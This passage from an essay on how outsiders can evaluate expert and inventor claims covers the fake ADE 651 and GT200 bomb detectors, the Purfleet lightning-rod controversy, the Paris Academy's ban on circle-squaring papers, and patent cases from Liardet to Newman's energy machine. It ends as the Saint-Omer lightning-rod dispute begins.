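A perfect score is often too much to demand. A detector that is right 90% of the time would get all 20 rounds of a two-choice test right only 12% of the time. If the judge requires 16 out of 20 instead, the detector passes 96% of the time, and a guesser still passes only 0.6% of the time. The judge also has to consider the number of claimants, because if 1,000 guessers each try ten two-choice rounds, about one of them will get a perfect score.

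The formula applies only if no hint of the answer reaches the claimant. A perfect score therefore shows that the claimant got the information somehow, possibly by peeping under the blindfold. Failure is easier to interpret if the claimant agreed beforehand that the conditions were fair.

### The ADE 651

More than two centuries after the Paris experiments, police at hundreds of checkpoints in Iraq were searching for car bombs with the ADE 651, a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna. It was made by the company of a British businessman, James McCormick. According to Schneier's *The Doghouse*, the company said the device could find guns, drugs, truffles and human bodies, among other things, through walls or from an aircraft three miles up. The operator was supposed to insert a card for the substance he wanted and walk until the antenna swung towards it. A Cambridge security researcher examined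 some of the cards and found only the kind of tag that shops use against theft (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2010).

McCormick sold more than 7,000 of these devices, according to Hone (2013), the judge who sentenced him in *R -v- James McCormick*. They were modelled on a failed golf-ball finder and cost under $50 each to make, and he charged between $2,500 and $30,000. One invoice showed sales of over $38 million to Iraq, and McCormick admitted to more than $50 million in all. Press reports in 2009 put Iraq's spending higher, at $85 million.

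General Jihad al-Jabiri, the Interior Ministry's bomb-disposal chief, firmly supported the detector. According to DefenceTalk's *Iraq explosives detection gadget does not work*, he said he cared that it detected bombs, "whether it's magic or scientific." That is a reasonable attitude for a buyer, and Paolo Sarpi had said much the same about the spyglass, but al-Jabiri's way of checking whether the detector worked was flawed.

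He challenged a New York Times reporter to try the device in his office, with a grenade and a machine pistol in plain view. In a passage quoted by the blog Taches d'huile (2009), the wand failed twice for the reporter but found the weapons every time a policeman held it. "You need more training," the general said. But the policeman could see the weapons, and he could have swung the loose antenna towards them with a slight tilt of the wrist, perhaps without knowing it.

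The Mexican physicists Mochán and Ramírez-Solís measured how much this matters by testing the GT200, a similar British device. Mexico had bought more than 940 of them for roughly $22,000 to $45,000 each. The army had refused an earlier offer of a scientific test, saying its contract with the seller did not allow one. In 2011 a judge ordered a test after soldiers used a GT200 to gather evidence in a drugs case. The physicists ran it in an abandoned ballroom, with over 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets hidden in one of eight boxes (*Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, 2013).

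The two army operators placed the boxes where they liked, inspected the room and signed a statement that the conditions were fair. In the first four rounds, the operator watched his colleague hide the sample, and the GT200 found it every time. By luck, this would happen once in 4,096 attempts. Then the operator left the room, and three coin tosses decided which box the sample went into. Over 20 rounds the device found it three times, compared with an average of two and a half times for guessing.

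The unblinded rounds ruled out most of the operators' later excuses. The operators complained of tiredness, stairs and an envelope they said smelled of marijuana, but the device had worked well in the same room when they knew the answer. One said the device often picked the box next to the right one, but the manual gave its error as two metres and the boxes stood about six metres apart.

The test's one flaw was that the operators learned their running score before the end, because they were tired and swapped places every five rounds. This may have discouraged them, but it could not have made a working detector appear to fail, since they had already missed all of the first five rounds.

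Thailand's government had run a simpler test of the GT200 in February 2010. According to a press report reprinted by Sniffex Questions (2010), officials hid explosives in one of four boxes, and the device found the right box in four of 20 trials, while guessing would find it in five on average. The prime minister stopped further purchases, but the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that security officials kept using the devices they had.

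Mochán and Ramírez-Solís write that every detector of this type, including the ADE 651, has failed in controlled tests. Iraq could have run such a test with a few cardboard boxes. In October 2009 bombers drove almost two tonnes of explosives into the centre of Baghdad and killed 153 people. Prosecutors later said that the bombs had passed through checkpoints equipped with the fake detectors, according to Corruption Tracker's *The worldwide fake bomb detector scam*. British police arrested McCormick in January 2010. The next month, a survey ordered by Iraq's prime minister found that the device "generally worked", as Plait (2010) complained in *Iraq still embracing the magic*.

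In 2013 a London jury found that McCormick had known his detectors were useless, and Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. Gary Bolton, who made the GT200, got seven years. An Iraqi court sentenced al-Jabiri to four years for corruption, which may have given him a reason not to want a better test.

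## Asking a panel of experts

In 1772 the Board of Ordnance, which stored Britain's gunpowder, wanted to know whether iron rods would protect its magazines at Purfleet, on the Thames, from lightning. It could not produce lightning to test them, so it asked people who knew about electricity. John Boddington of the Office of Ordnance put the question to the Royal Society in a letter dated 1 July, and the Society appointed a committee of five.

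One of the five was Benjamin Franklin, who had invented the lightning rod. The others were Henry Cavendish, William Watson, John Robertson and Benjamin Wilson, a portrait painter who had experimented with electricity for decades. *A Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* described five brick magazines, each about 160 feet long, with barrels piled up to the arches. The barrels had copper hoops, and lightning jumping from hoop to hoop could easily have set off the powder. A few years earlier, lightning had blown up a magazine at Brescia in Italy and destroyed much of the town. The committee advised the Board to dig a well at each end of every magazine and run metal from the water up to an iron rod. The rod would rise ten feet above the roof and end in a sharp copper point.

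Wilson agreed to everything except the pointed tip, which he thought would solicit lightning that might otherwise have passed over. His *Observations upon Lightning, and the Method of Securing Buildings from Its Effects* cited experiments shown to the committee in which a point had twelve times the effect of a blunt end. He argued that if clouds behaved in the same way, a cloud that acted on a point 1,200 yards away would not act on a blunt rod until it came within 100 yards. Franklin had at one time held that points would prevent a strike by silently drawing off a cloud's electricity. Wilson replied that lightning had already struck several sharp rods violently.

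The Society printed Wilson's dissent with the report. The University of St Andrews' *The Acts of God Committee* calls this unusual for a body that listened to papers in silence and chose what to publish by secret ballot. Printing the dissent helped the Board, which could see that all five men wanted earthed metal on the magazines and disagreed only about the rod's tip.

### Choosing between experts

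The Board could not settle the disagreement by studying electricity. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argued that people in this position, whom he called novices, can still have good reasons for believing one expert over another. He described five kinds of evidence they can use, and the Board had some of each in 1772.

| Goldman's evidence | What the Board could see |
|---|---|
| How well each side argues and answers objections | Wilson wrote a long paper; the committee replied with a short note |
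| Whether other experts agree | Four members signed and one dissented |
| What third parties think of the experts | The Royal Society had chosen all five |
| Interests and biases | Franklin was defending his own invention; Wilson had opposed points in print since 1764 |
| Track records | Rods had worked for nearly twenty years |

Goldman thought that track records might be the most useful of these. A novice cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but he can check on the day whether the astronomer was right. The committee said that lightning rods had succeeded in every case it knew of. This was good evidence for having rods, but it didn't help in choosing between pointed and blunt tips, because blunt conductors had a good record too. The Eddystone lighthouse had carried a blunt conductor for twelve years without damage. Lightning had also struck St Paul's Cathedral, and part of its blunt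 iron conductors looked afterwards as if they had been nearly red hot. Wilson pointed out that Franklin had sat on the committee for St Paul's and had not insisted on points.

Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence when they copy one another. Suppose an expert endorses a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and nine independent endorsements multiply them by 4⁹, or about 262,000. But if eight of the nine repeat whatever the first one says, the nine endorsements still multiply the odds only by four, because the followers would also have endorsed a false claim. If each follower instead copies half the time and judges for himself the other half, then once the first expert has endorsed a claim, each follower endorses it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false. Each follower's endorsement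 therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and all nine together multiply them by about 100.

Committee members talk before they sign, so their judgments are less independent than those of Michael Lok's assayers, who worked at separate furnaces. A signature also covers the whole report, including parts the signer may have no view on. Wilson wrote that some members had called the choice of lightning rod tip "a matter of mere indifference", but they signed a recommendation for points. Their signatures were therefore almost no evidence that points were better.

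Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use Goldman's list when they most need it. He accepts that the five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people rely on them. But a well-prepared debater can out-argue a real expert in front of an audience that doesn't know the subject. Counting the experts on each side doesn't avoid the problem, because a novice would have to know the field to tell whether its members defer to each other too much. Scientists depend on one another all the time, and usually they are right to; a biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Levy concludes that the list only helps people extend the trust they already have to new sources, so it works for those who trust the right people to begin with.

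This describes the Board quite well. It trusted the committee because it already trusted the Royal Society. Levy's argument about track records is less convincing when everyone can see the outcome. A storekeeper who knew nothing about electricity could see whether a building with a lightning rod had burned down.

### The strike of 15 May 1777

The Board met at Purfleet in a tall house 150 yards from the magazines. In 1772 the committee first decided that this house needed no rod because its lead roof and pipes already ran down to wells. Wilson called it inconsistent to insist on points for the magazines but not the house, and at the next meeting the committee added a pointed rod.

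Lightning hit that house at about six in the evening on 15 May 1777. *Sundry Papers Relative to an Accident from Lightning at Purfleet*, by Watson, Cavendish and colleagues, includes the letters of Edward Nickson, the storekeeper, who had been watching a heavy cloud from his back parlour. The flash dented the lead around an iron cramp at one corner of the parapet and knocked off about a square foot of stone and a brick. The pointed rod, 46 feet away, was unmarked.

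A second committee from the Society inspected the damage. It found that the lightning had jumped seven inches through wet brick and mortar, from the cramp to a lead plate that joined the gutter, and had left no trace beyond that point. The committee took this as proof that the earthed metal had prevented worse damage, and advised the Board to connect the cramps to the earthed metal too.

Wilson dissented again. Franklin had written that lightning never damaged buildings with metal roofs and metal spouts running into the ground, but it had now damaged one. "There is no getting rid of the fact," Wilson told the Society. He added that the king's own house had pointed rods.

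Wilson was right that the strike disproved Franklin's "never", and it also counted against the idea that a point would silently discharge a cloud. But it was poor evidence that points attract lightning, because lightning that the rod had attracted would probably have hit the rod rather than a cramp 46 feet away. The committee had the better argument, since the damage did stop where the lightning reached earthed metal. Neither side could say what would have happened with a blunt rod on the roof.

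### A thunderstorm in the Pantheon

Wilson then appealed to George III. With the Board's support, he built an artificial thundercloud in the Pantheon, an assembly hall in Oxford Street, and the king came to watch the experiment. Wilson joined the rims of 120 drums into a cylinder 155 feet long, covered most of it with tinfoil, hung it from silk cords and charged it with a glass electrical machine. The cylinder was too big to move, so he had a model of the Board's house built at a thirty-sixth of its real size, and a falling weight pulled the model along a track under the cylinder.

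The model drew a spark from the cylinder when the sharp rod on its roof was about five inches away. With a rounded rod of the same length, it passed under the cylinder without drawing a spark. Wilson also made six pairs of trials with the model standing still. In these, the spark jumped between two and six and a half inches to the point, but always less than an inch to the rounded end. In other experiments he set off gunpowder with a faint glow and no spark, which was bound to interest the Board.

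The results depended heavily on how Wilson arranged the apparatus. In the trials with the model at rest, the spark came from a second, smaller conductor separated from the main cylinder by a gap. When he closed the gap, the result reversed. The rounded end now drew sparks from a considerable distance, while the point drew little or nothing even when it almost touched, unless somebody moved it suddenly. Franklin would have expected this of a point that discharged a cloud quietly. Wilson reported the result but set it aside because he thought two separate conductors were more like real clouds.

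Nobody knew enough about thunderclouds to say which arrangement was closer to nature, and the scale made any comparison doubtful. Five inches above the model corresponds to 15 feet above the real house, much lower than a thundercloud. Wilson also judged how much charge remained in the cylinder by how much it hurt to touch, although he admitted this method was uncertain.

The Board sent Wilson's paper to the Society and asked for its advice. In March 1778 nine members replied that his experiments and reasons were "inconclusive". They recommended more rods, with tips "as acutely pointed as possible". Five of the nine had signed one of the earlier Purfleet reports, so this was hardly an independent opinion. The panel was right that Wilson's experiments were inconclusive, but it did not explain why, and it gave the Board no evidence that sharp points were better.

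### The king and the American war

The dispute over pointed rods began before the American war. Wilson published his objections to points in 1764 and dissented from the committee in 1772, three years before the fighting. By 1777 Britain was at war with its American colonies and Franklin was in Paris seeking French help for the rebels, so people in London could associate pointed rods with Franklin's rebellion and blunt ones with the king.

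George III seems to have replaced the points of the lightning rods on his own house with blunt ends. Franklin heard about it and wrote in a letter of October 1777 that the change mattered little to him, and that he would rather the king had given up lightning rods altogether.

According to a popular story, the king also ordered Sir John Pringle, the Society's president, to reverse its opinion, and Pringle lost his post after answering that he could not reverse the laws of nature. The papers that Watson and colleagues published do not support this. In them, the Board politely asks the Society whether anything more could be done, and Pringle, as president, is the first to sign the report against Wilson, four months after Wilson had sent his results to the king. Pringle did leave office later in 1778. The published papers cannot rule out private pressure, but any such pressure did not change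 the panel's advice.

### What the panel got right

Charles Moore, Graydon Aulich and William Rison put sharp and blunt rods side by side under thunderclouds in New Mexico. In *Measurements of lightning rod responses to nearby strikes* (2000), they reported that in seven years lightning had hit none of the sharp rods and twelve of the blunt ones, whose tips were between 12.7 and 25.4 millimetres across. *Lightning Rod Improvement Studies*, which Moore's group published the same year, found that moderately blunt rods also received strikes better than very blunt ones. The sharp rods were probably not hit because a sharp point leaks charge into the air around it, which weakens the electric field at the tip.

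Wilson was right to recommend blunt rods, but he did so because he thought they would attract less lightning. The field tests suggest that they attract more, which is an advantage because lightning that hits the rod does not hit the roof. The panel was wrong to prefer pointed rods and insisted on them too firmly.

The Board still did well to follow the panel. Everyone on it, including Wilson, wanted a thick metal path from the roof to wet ground, and this mattered far more than the shape of the rod's tip. The 1778 committee also said that the most secure option was to cover the magazine roofs entirely with lead and connect the lead to the wells, which would have helped with any kind of rod. The Society continued to monitor the site, where one of the magazines still stands, and Cavendish and Blagden's *Official report on the lightning conductors at Purfleet* dates from June 1796.

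The Board could have learned more from the same experts by asking each one, before they met, to write down how sure he was of each part of the plan and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. The answers would have shown strong agreement about earthing and much weaker opinions about pointed tips, so the Board would have known that it did not need to spend five years worrying about the tips.

### The Paris Academy's examinations

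The 1699 regulations of the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris required it to examine, when the king ordered, any machine whose inventor wanted a royal privilege, and to certify whether the machine was new and useful. The Academy appointed one or more of its members as commissioners to study the claim and report to the rest. In 1738 it examined Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical flute player, more thoroughly than anyone inspected the chess-playing Turk in the years it was exhibited, and confirmed that the mechanism sounded the flute by the same actions as a human player.

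People also sent the Academy solutions to problems it had not posed. The most popular was squaring the circle, constructing a square of exactly the same area as a given circle with ruler and compass alone. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, counts more than 300 papers on it between 1686 and 1775. About one author in ten asked for a reward, often because of a false rumour that arose from confusion with the prizes for finding longitude.

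The commissioners could reject many of these papers without finding the mistake. A circle is larger than any polygon drawn inside it and smaller than any drawn around it. François Nicole, a member of the Academy, calculated tables of such polygons with more and more sides. These gave close limits for π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and any supposedly exact value outside those limits had to be wrong. In 1751 an author named Clerget offered 3.14159293, but Nicole's polygon of 24,576 sides showed that π was less than 3.14159268.

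The tables made the decision easy, but they did not persuade Clerget, who published a reply accusing Nicole of rounding errors and of being both judge and party in the case. The commissioners spent much of their time trying to persuade authors. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert wrote six reports in the 1740s on papers by a monk named Ancelot, who kept repeating the same error, and d'Alembert came to think the work was pointless. Other members, including Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, still hoped to teach the circle-squarers some geometry. Jeaurat handled almost all of their papers for more than ten years, until he took over an astronomical yearbook in 1775 and had much less time for them.

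### The refusal of 1775

That spring Dufé de la Frainaye, a valet to the duke of Orléans, sent in another attempt to square the circle. He put π at 256/81, or about 3.16, and believed that the square root of a number was an eighth of it. On 3 May the Academy considered whether to keep examining papers on squaring the circle and a few similar subjects. The minutes record a ban only on circle-squaring papers, but according to Jacob it also covered perpetual motion and dividing an angle into three equal parts.

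The Academy had long suspected that the circle could not be squared. In 1701 it remarked in its published proceedings that geometers would long since have declared the problem impossible if they had accepted strong likelihood instead of proof. Geometers still had no proof in 1775, and Ferdinand Lindemann did not supply one until 1882. The case against perpetual motion was also incomplete. The Academy called it absolutely impossible in its published explanation, while *Perpetual Movement*, an entry in an early Encyclopaedia Britannica, said only that there was "reason to think" so. Schaffer says in his interview with Turner that ruling out every kind of perpetual motion required thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, which did not exist until the 1830s and 1840s at the earliest.

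The Academy relied partly on experience, citing in its statement more than seventy years of useless argument with circle-squarers. But even 300 failures in a row do not show that success is impossible. If one claim in 100 were genuine, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 300 false ones in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). To be more confident, the Academy also needed mathematical or physical reasons.

The more valuable a genuine discovery would be, the more confident the Academy had to be that claims were false before refusing to examine them. If *b* is the share of claims that are genuine, *V* the value of finding a genuine one and *c* the cost of examining each claim, then examining them is worthwhile only if *bV* is greater than *c*. For squaring the circle, *V* was small because approximations to π were good enough for practical use. A genuine perpetual motion machine would have been worth an enormous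 amount, so the Academy could refuse to look only if it thought *b* was practically zero. The mechanical argument against overbalanced wheels justified that belief for machines driven by falling weights, but it was weaker for machines that supposedly ran on some unknown force.

The Academy could easily have guarded against this by refusing to read any more designs but agreeing to look at a working machine. The inventor would have had to deliver the machine to the Academy's rooms and leave it running there on a stand the Academy had built. Few people would have met this condition, but a genuine inventor could have.

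The Academy turned away nothing genuine under the ban, which it kept narrow, and it went on examining other strange claims, including animal magnetism in 1784. But it refused the banned claims without testing them or pointing out mistakes, and some claimants resented this. The Academy said the ban would protect families from ruin. Jacob thinks this was exaggerated, since only about ten of roughly 150 authors behaved unreasonably in defending their work. One of the ten, a Lyon physician named Jacques Mathulon, bet a large sum in the 1720s that nobody could refute him. Nicole did, and a court had to make Mathulon pay.

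The ban did not reach everyone it was meant for. In 1785 Pierre Lanous, who had been too poor to go to school, wrote to the Academy that after five years of work he had found a way to square the circle, and asked for the prize.

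## Patents: requiring the inventor to explain the invention

The Paris Academy had to work out for itself whether a machine deserved a royal privilege. Modern patent law shifts much of that work to the inventor, who must supply a specification, a written description from which a skilled worker could make the invention. A court that cannot follow the description can still ask whether a skilled worker has built the invention from it.

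### Privileges without explanations

Early privileges often required no written explanation. A Venetian law of 1474 created what *The Diffusion of New Institutions* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2017) calls the first regularized patent system. It gave ten years' protection to anyone who registered a device that was new to the territory and ready to use. In Spain, Jerónimo de Ayanz had a diver stay under the river at Valladolid for over an hour in 1602 while Philip III watched. Four years later, Ayanz received a privilege covering about fifty inventions.

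Rulers mostly wanted the new industry, not an explanation of how it worked. Kostylo's *From gunpowder to print* quotes an English book of 1581 that praised Venice for rewarding anyone who brought in a new art "whereby the people may be set to work". English grants to foreign craftsmen sometimes required them to train local apprentices, which passed on the skill without a written description.

Specifications appeared in England in the early eighteenth century. Aizenman's *Persons of Skill and Matters of Opinion* dates the general requirement to 1742. Inventors usually filed them some months after getting the patent, and no official checked their quality.

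At first the courts also paid little attention to whether a patent explained the invention. In 1766 Peter Dollond sued a rival optician, James Champneys, over his father's patent for a telescope lens. Champneys had two instrument makers ready to support his argument that nobody could make the lens from the patent. He lost, and the damages bankrupted him. The courts cared more that the Dollonds had brought the lens to the public, although another man had made one earlier and kept it to himself.

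### Liardet's stucco

Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of the King's Bench, changed this in 1778 in a case about stucco, a coating that makes a wall look like stone. Ordinary stucco did badly in English weather. John Liardet, a Swiss clergyman, had patented an oil-based version in 1773 and gone into partnership with the architect Robert Adam and his brothers. They sued John Johnson, a builder who had patented his own oil stucco in 1777.

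Liardet's specification listed sand, lead, limestone and oil. Johnson's recipe had blood serum and no lead. James Hollis, who worked for the Adams, testified that he always mixed the stucco as Liardet's specification directed and never used blood. Bryan Higgins, a chemist working for Liardet's side, had tested several mixtures and found that blood made no difference, lead made a large one, and stucco from a house Johnson had plastered was much the same as Liardet's. According to Mansfield's notes, Johnson's side admitted using that composition.

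Mansfield asked the jury whether Johnson had used Liardet's invention, whether it was new, and whether the specification taught others to make it. According to a law report, *Liardet And Adams v Johnson And Another*, he held that in return for protection, the inventor must describe the invention so as to "teach an artist [craftsman], when your term is out, to make it". Mansfield told the jurors that even the weights of the ingredients mattered, because one man had complained that he could not make the stucco. They found for Liardet in February 1778, and he won again at a second trial in July.

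Mansfield's last question is easier for an outsider to answer than whether an inventor's theory is true. A juror who knew nothing about why oil dries could decide it by listening to plasterers who had tried the recipe. But a plasterer could follow the recipe without knowing how long the stucco would last. Witnesses had praised its durability, and one cited Mansfield's own house, where it had lasted four years. By 1780 its defects were becoming obvious, and Lord Stanhope was claiming heavy damages from the Adams.

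Johnson's patent was worse, since its recipe contained nothing to make the oil dry and so, Aizenman notes, would not have produced a usable stucco. Johnson still got the patent because nobody had to mix the stucco before it was granted.

Higgins seems to have learned from the case. When he patented his own cement in 1779, he gave exact quantities, and the next year he published the experiments behind them.

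### Arkwright's machines

Richard Arkwright, the cotton manufacturer, patented a spinning machine in 1769 with a drawing that showed the whole machine. His 1775 patent covered machines that prepared fibres for spinning, mainly by carding, or combing them straight. For this patent he drew ten separate parts, from different angles and without a common scale. The clerk who wrote its text later testified that Arkwright had wanted it as obscure as possible.

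Arkwright first tried to enforce the 1775 patent in 1781, against a mill owner named Charles Mordaunt. Mordaunt admitted copying the machines but argued that the specification was worthless. One of Arkwright's workmen remarked in court that Mordaunt's copy needed lead weights to work properly. Mordaunt's lawyers then got another workman to admit that Arkwright's machines had used such weights and that the specification did not mention them. The jury found for Mordaunt without leaving the courtroom.

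In February 1785 Arkwright sued another manufacturer, Peter Nightingale, and called five witnesses who swore they had built the machine, or parts of it, from the specification. His barrister argued that one such witness outweighed five hundred people who merely thought this impossible. Lord Loughborough, who presided, told the jurors they only had to decide whether they believed the five. The jurors believed them, and Arkwright won.

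That June the Crown brought a case to cancel the patent, and its lawyers questioned four of the builders much more closely.

| Builder | February 1785 | June 1785 |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Wise, inventor and musician | Built it after only a cursory look at an older machine | Did not appear |
| Thomas Wood, weaver and Arkwright's brother-in-law | Built it without guidance | Had needed only four of the ten drawings |
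| John Stead, engineer | Built parts of it from the drawings | Admitted that the text left out details of the rollers |
| William Allen, lathe worker | Built a model without ever examining a carding machine | Had consulted Whitmore |
| William Whitmore, clockmaker | Built it after about an hour with the text | Had talked to Arkwright for two or three hours and learned about a hidden cylinder from Stead |

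Loughborough's reasoning was sound if the builders had used only the text and the ordinary knowledge of their trade, because one success would then show that the text was enough for at least one skilled man. A conversation with the inventor makes the test unreliable, because it can supply what the text leaves out. Arkwright also chose and paid the builders. If one mechanic in ten could guess the missing details, Arkwright could have found five successes by trying about fifty men and calling only those five as witnesses. There is no evidence that he did this, but the court could not know how many men had tried.

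John Immison, a clockmaker used to building from drawings, testified for the Crown that he could not make the machine from Arkwright's drawings. Arkwright's barrister got him to agree that he would now add a roller missing from one of them, but Immison had just heard the machine explained in court. Francis Buller, the presiding judge, told the jury that if Immison could complete the machine, that was "his ingenuity, and not the specification of the inventor".

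The jury found against Arkwright at once, and he lost the patent. His specification may not have been the only reason, because Buller had also asked whether the machine was new and whether Arkwright had invented it. Elizabeth Hargreaves, widow of the spinning jenny's inventor, had watched a model of the machine running and sworn that its crank was exactly like her husband's.

It would have been much easier in 1775 to test fairly whether builders could make the machines from the specification. An official could have given the new specification to a few competent mechanics, kept them away from Arkwright, and written down every question they needed to ask. By 1785, so many people had seen or copied the machines that it was hard to find a skilled builder who knew nothing about them.

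### What a specification leaves out

Arkwright's omissions were at least partly deliberate. In a 1782 petition, he admitted that he had kept his description obscure, and said he had done so to protect an invention of national importance. He may have sincerely wanted to keep it from the French, but he was asking for the protection of a patent while withholding the explanation he owed in return.

Other gaps are harder to blame on the inventor, who may keep changing a design and not know which details a stranger will need. James Watt, the steam engine maker, testified for Arkwright in February 1785 that he thought he could have built the machine, but could also have described it better. After the June verdict he wrote to Arkwright that nobody could describe a complicated machine clearly enough to prevent a court from finding fault with the text. Watt had a valuable patent of his own to protect,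 but his argument had some merit. One of Arkwright's workmen said that developing the machinery had taken about 1,200 experiments over five years, and that they had not always cut grooves in the same rollers.

Watt also thought that a specification need not repeat what people in the trade already know. That is reasonable, since otherwise every patent would have to teach basic skills such as using a file. But courts then have to decide how much skill to expect of the reader. Loughborough was satisfied if some skilled men could follow the specification, while Buller counted it against Arkwright that even very ingenious men struggled with his. Buller's standard suited the patent bargain better, because the public gains little from a specification that only the best mechanics can use.

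Some skill cannot be put into words. Loughborough told his jury that James Brindley, the canal engineer, had been the ablest mechanic the country ever produced but could not explain his work. Larcum Kendall had Harrison's watch to copy as well as a description. For inventions like these, the old requirement to train apprentices was a better safeguard than a specification, and a judge could reasonably demand both.

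### Morse's claim to a result

Inventors sometimes claim more than they have explained. Samuel Morse described his telegraph in detail in his patent, but his eighth claim covered any use of electric current to print signs or letters at a distance, whatever the machinery. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), the US Supreme Court upheld his claims to what he had described and rejected the eighth.

Chief Justice Roger Taney objected that Morse was claiming methods he had not described and could not describe, because he had not invented them. If the claim had been allowed, anyone who later found a simpler way to print at a distance, using none of Morse's apparatus, would have needed Morse's permission to use it. Morse could also have adopted new methods himself without explaining them to the public.

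Justice Robert Grier dissented. He thought that someone who discovers a whole new art deserves more than the rights to one set of machinery, since a rival can alter the machinery slightly and still take the idea. This is a real drawback of Taney's rule. But a court can have someone build the telegraph that Morse described, which would show that his method works but not that any other does. His text does not explain how to build every other telegraph, so a court could not check a claim to all of them.

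### Selden's car

George Selden, a patent lawyer in Rochester, New York, applied in 1879 for a patent on a carriage driven by a petrol engine. He had not built the carriage. He delayed the grant until 1895 by repeatedly amending the application. A patent then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so his covered a period when people were making cars. Many American manufacturers agreed to pay royalties. Henry Ford refused, and the patent's owners sued in 1903.

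During the case, Selden's side built a vehicle to the old specification to show that the design was practical. It moved under its own power, though not well. The vehicle was more useful evidence than another expert's opinion, but its builders knew far more about engines than a mechanic of 1879 could have. Buller's remark about Immison applies to them too, since they could easily have corrected a fault in the design without noticing that they were adding anything.

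A trial judge upheld Selden's patent in 1909. In January 1911 the appeals court agreed that it was valid but ruled that Ford had not infringed it. Selden had described a car with a type of engine developed by George Brayton, in which the fuel burns gradually as it enters the cylinder. Ford used the type associated with Nikolaus Otto, which compresses the fuel and air together and then ignites them. The court refused to extend the patent to an engine that Selden had passed over. The vehicle was not evidence on this point, because it showed only that his own design would run.

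### Newman's energy machine

A patent is poor evidence that an invention works, because nobody tests most specifications as thoroughly as Arkwright's opponents tested his. Patent examiners normally work from the documents, and *Patently Impossible* (Seymore, 2011) cites a finding that few patents are litigated and 95% are never used.

American examiners are stricter about perpetual motion. *Inoperability*, a chapter on patent law, explains that they reject claims that conflict with accepted science, on the grounds that an invention that does not work is not useful and that no one can describe how to use it. The Patent Office will not examine a perpetual motion application without a working prototype, according to IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011).

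In 1980 Joseph Newman of Mississippi applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". The battery-powered device had a heavy magnet that turned near a very large coil of copper wire. The Patent Office's appeal board did not doubt that a skilled worker could build a motor from his drawings, but it denied that the motor could put out more energy than it took in. Building the device from his description could therefore show whether Newman had described a motor, but not whether his main claim was true.

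Newman sued, and the court appointed a former head of the Patent Office as special master to study the case. The special master found the evidence in Newman's favour overwhelming. The Office had no measurements to contradict it. The judge did not accept the special master's finding, and in October 1985 he ordered Newman to hand over a machine for testing by the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. *In re Newman*, an article in the Akron Law Review, describes how an appeals court allowed the tests but struck down orders that would have let the government dismantle or destroy the machine.

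The Bureau did not need to take Joseph Newman's device apart to test it. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986) explain in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* that nobody had asked them to examine the theory. They measured the power leaving the batteries and the power reaching a resistor connected across the coil, using at least two methods for each. Every measurement showed less power coming out than going in. After they corrected for known errors, the output was between 27% and 67% of the input. The range of 27% to 77% in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988) comes from the uncorrected figures.

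Newman's main witness, a physicist named Roger Hastings, thought that sharp spikes of current might be recharging the batteries. He and two others said they had seen exhausted batteries recover after running the machine. The Bureau had filtered out the spikes to get accurate readings, but Hebner and colleagues had measured the power the filter removed and found it was less than 3% of the rest. Leaving that power out of the input also made the machine look slightly more efficient than it was. The Bureau's meters showed a net flow of power out of the batteries.

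They did not measure how long the batteries lasted, which would have answered the witnesses more directly. Spent dry cells often recover a little when they rest, so the witnesses could have been honestly reporting what they saw. Comparing the machine's batteries with identical ones left on a shelf would have shown whether the machine had any effect on them.

Newman's behaviour also counted against him. When the Bureau asked him where it should measure the output, his lawyer advised him not to answer. He had insisted on the right to watch the tests but never came, and he raised no objection to the test plan when he saw it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia inferred from this that he knew the tests would go against him. It ruled against him in February 1988, both because the machine did not do what he claimed and because his patent application did not explain how to get the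 extra energy. He argued his own appeal before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and lost in July 1989.

The Patent Office's board had described a simpler test in 1982, although it did not propose it as a test. A machine that produces more energy than it consumes can feed some of its output back into itself and run forever with no outside supply. Newman brought 116 batteries when he came to the Bureau to set up his machine, and he could have removed them and connected the output to the input.

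## Rival experts before judges and juries

The court that heard Joseph Newman's case could send his machine to a government laboratory. Most courts have only the witnesses that the two sides bring, who often disagree about subjects neither judge nor jury has studied. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that each side has a motive to find the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to rule on the points in dispute.

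If an expert's argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of checking the false one. An opponent who knows the subject can point to that step, so the judge has to check only one. Mordaunt's lawyers did something like this to Richard Arkwright in 1781, when they got his workman to admit that the machines needed weights the specification left out. The jurors did not have to understand carding to see the problem. Proposals for AI debate, in which two systems argue before a weaker judge, also rely on opponents to reduce how much the judge has to check.

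This works only if the opponent can find the mistake and the judge can settle the point once it is in the open.

### The Saint-Omer lightning rod

In May 1780 Charles Dominique de Vissery, a lawyer and amateur scientist in Saint-Omer, in northern France, put a lightning rod on his chimney. It was a gilded sword blade screwed to a ten-foot iron bar, with a weathervane shaped like a globe shooting out darts. A 57-foot tin pipe ran down the wall of the house next door, and a chain led from the pipe into a well.

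The rod stood for about a month without trouble. Then, according to Vissery's lawyer, a neighbour who had fought Vissery in court over a shared wall started a petition, and five or six people signed it. They said the rod would bring down lightning on the whole street. They also blamed lightning rods for the death of the scientist Bernoulli, who had died of an illness. On 14 June the aldermen ordered Vissery to remove the rod within 24 hours. He asked for a hearing and lost again, and a crowd gathered outside his house. Some people wanted to shoot the rod down and others wanted to burn the house. The town's military commander advised Vissery to give way, so he took down the sword blade but quietly put up a shorter point in its place.

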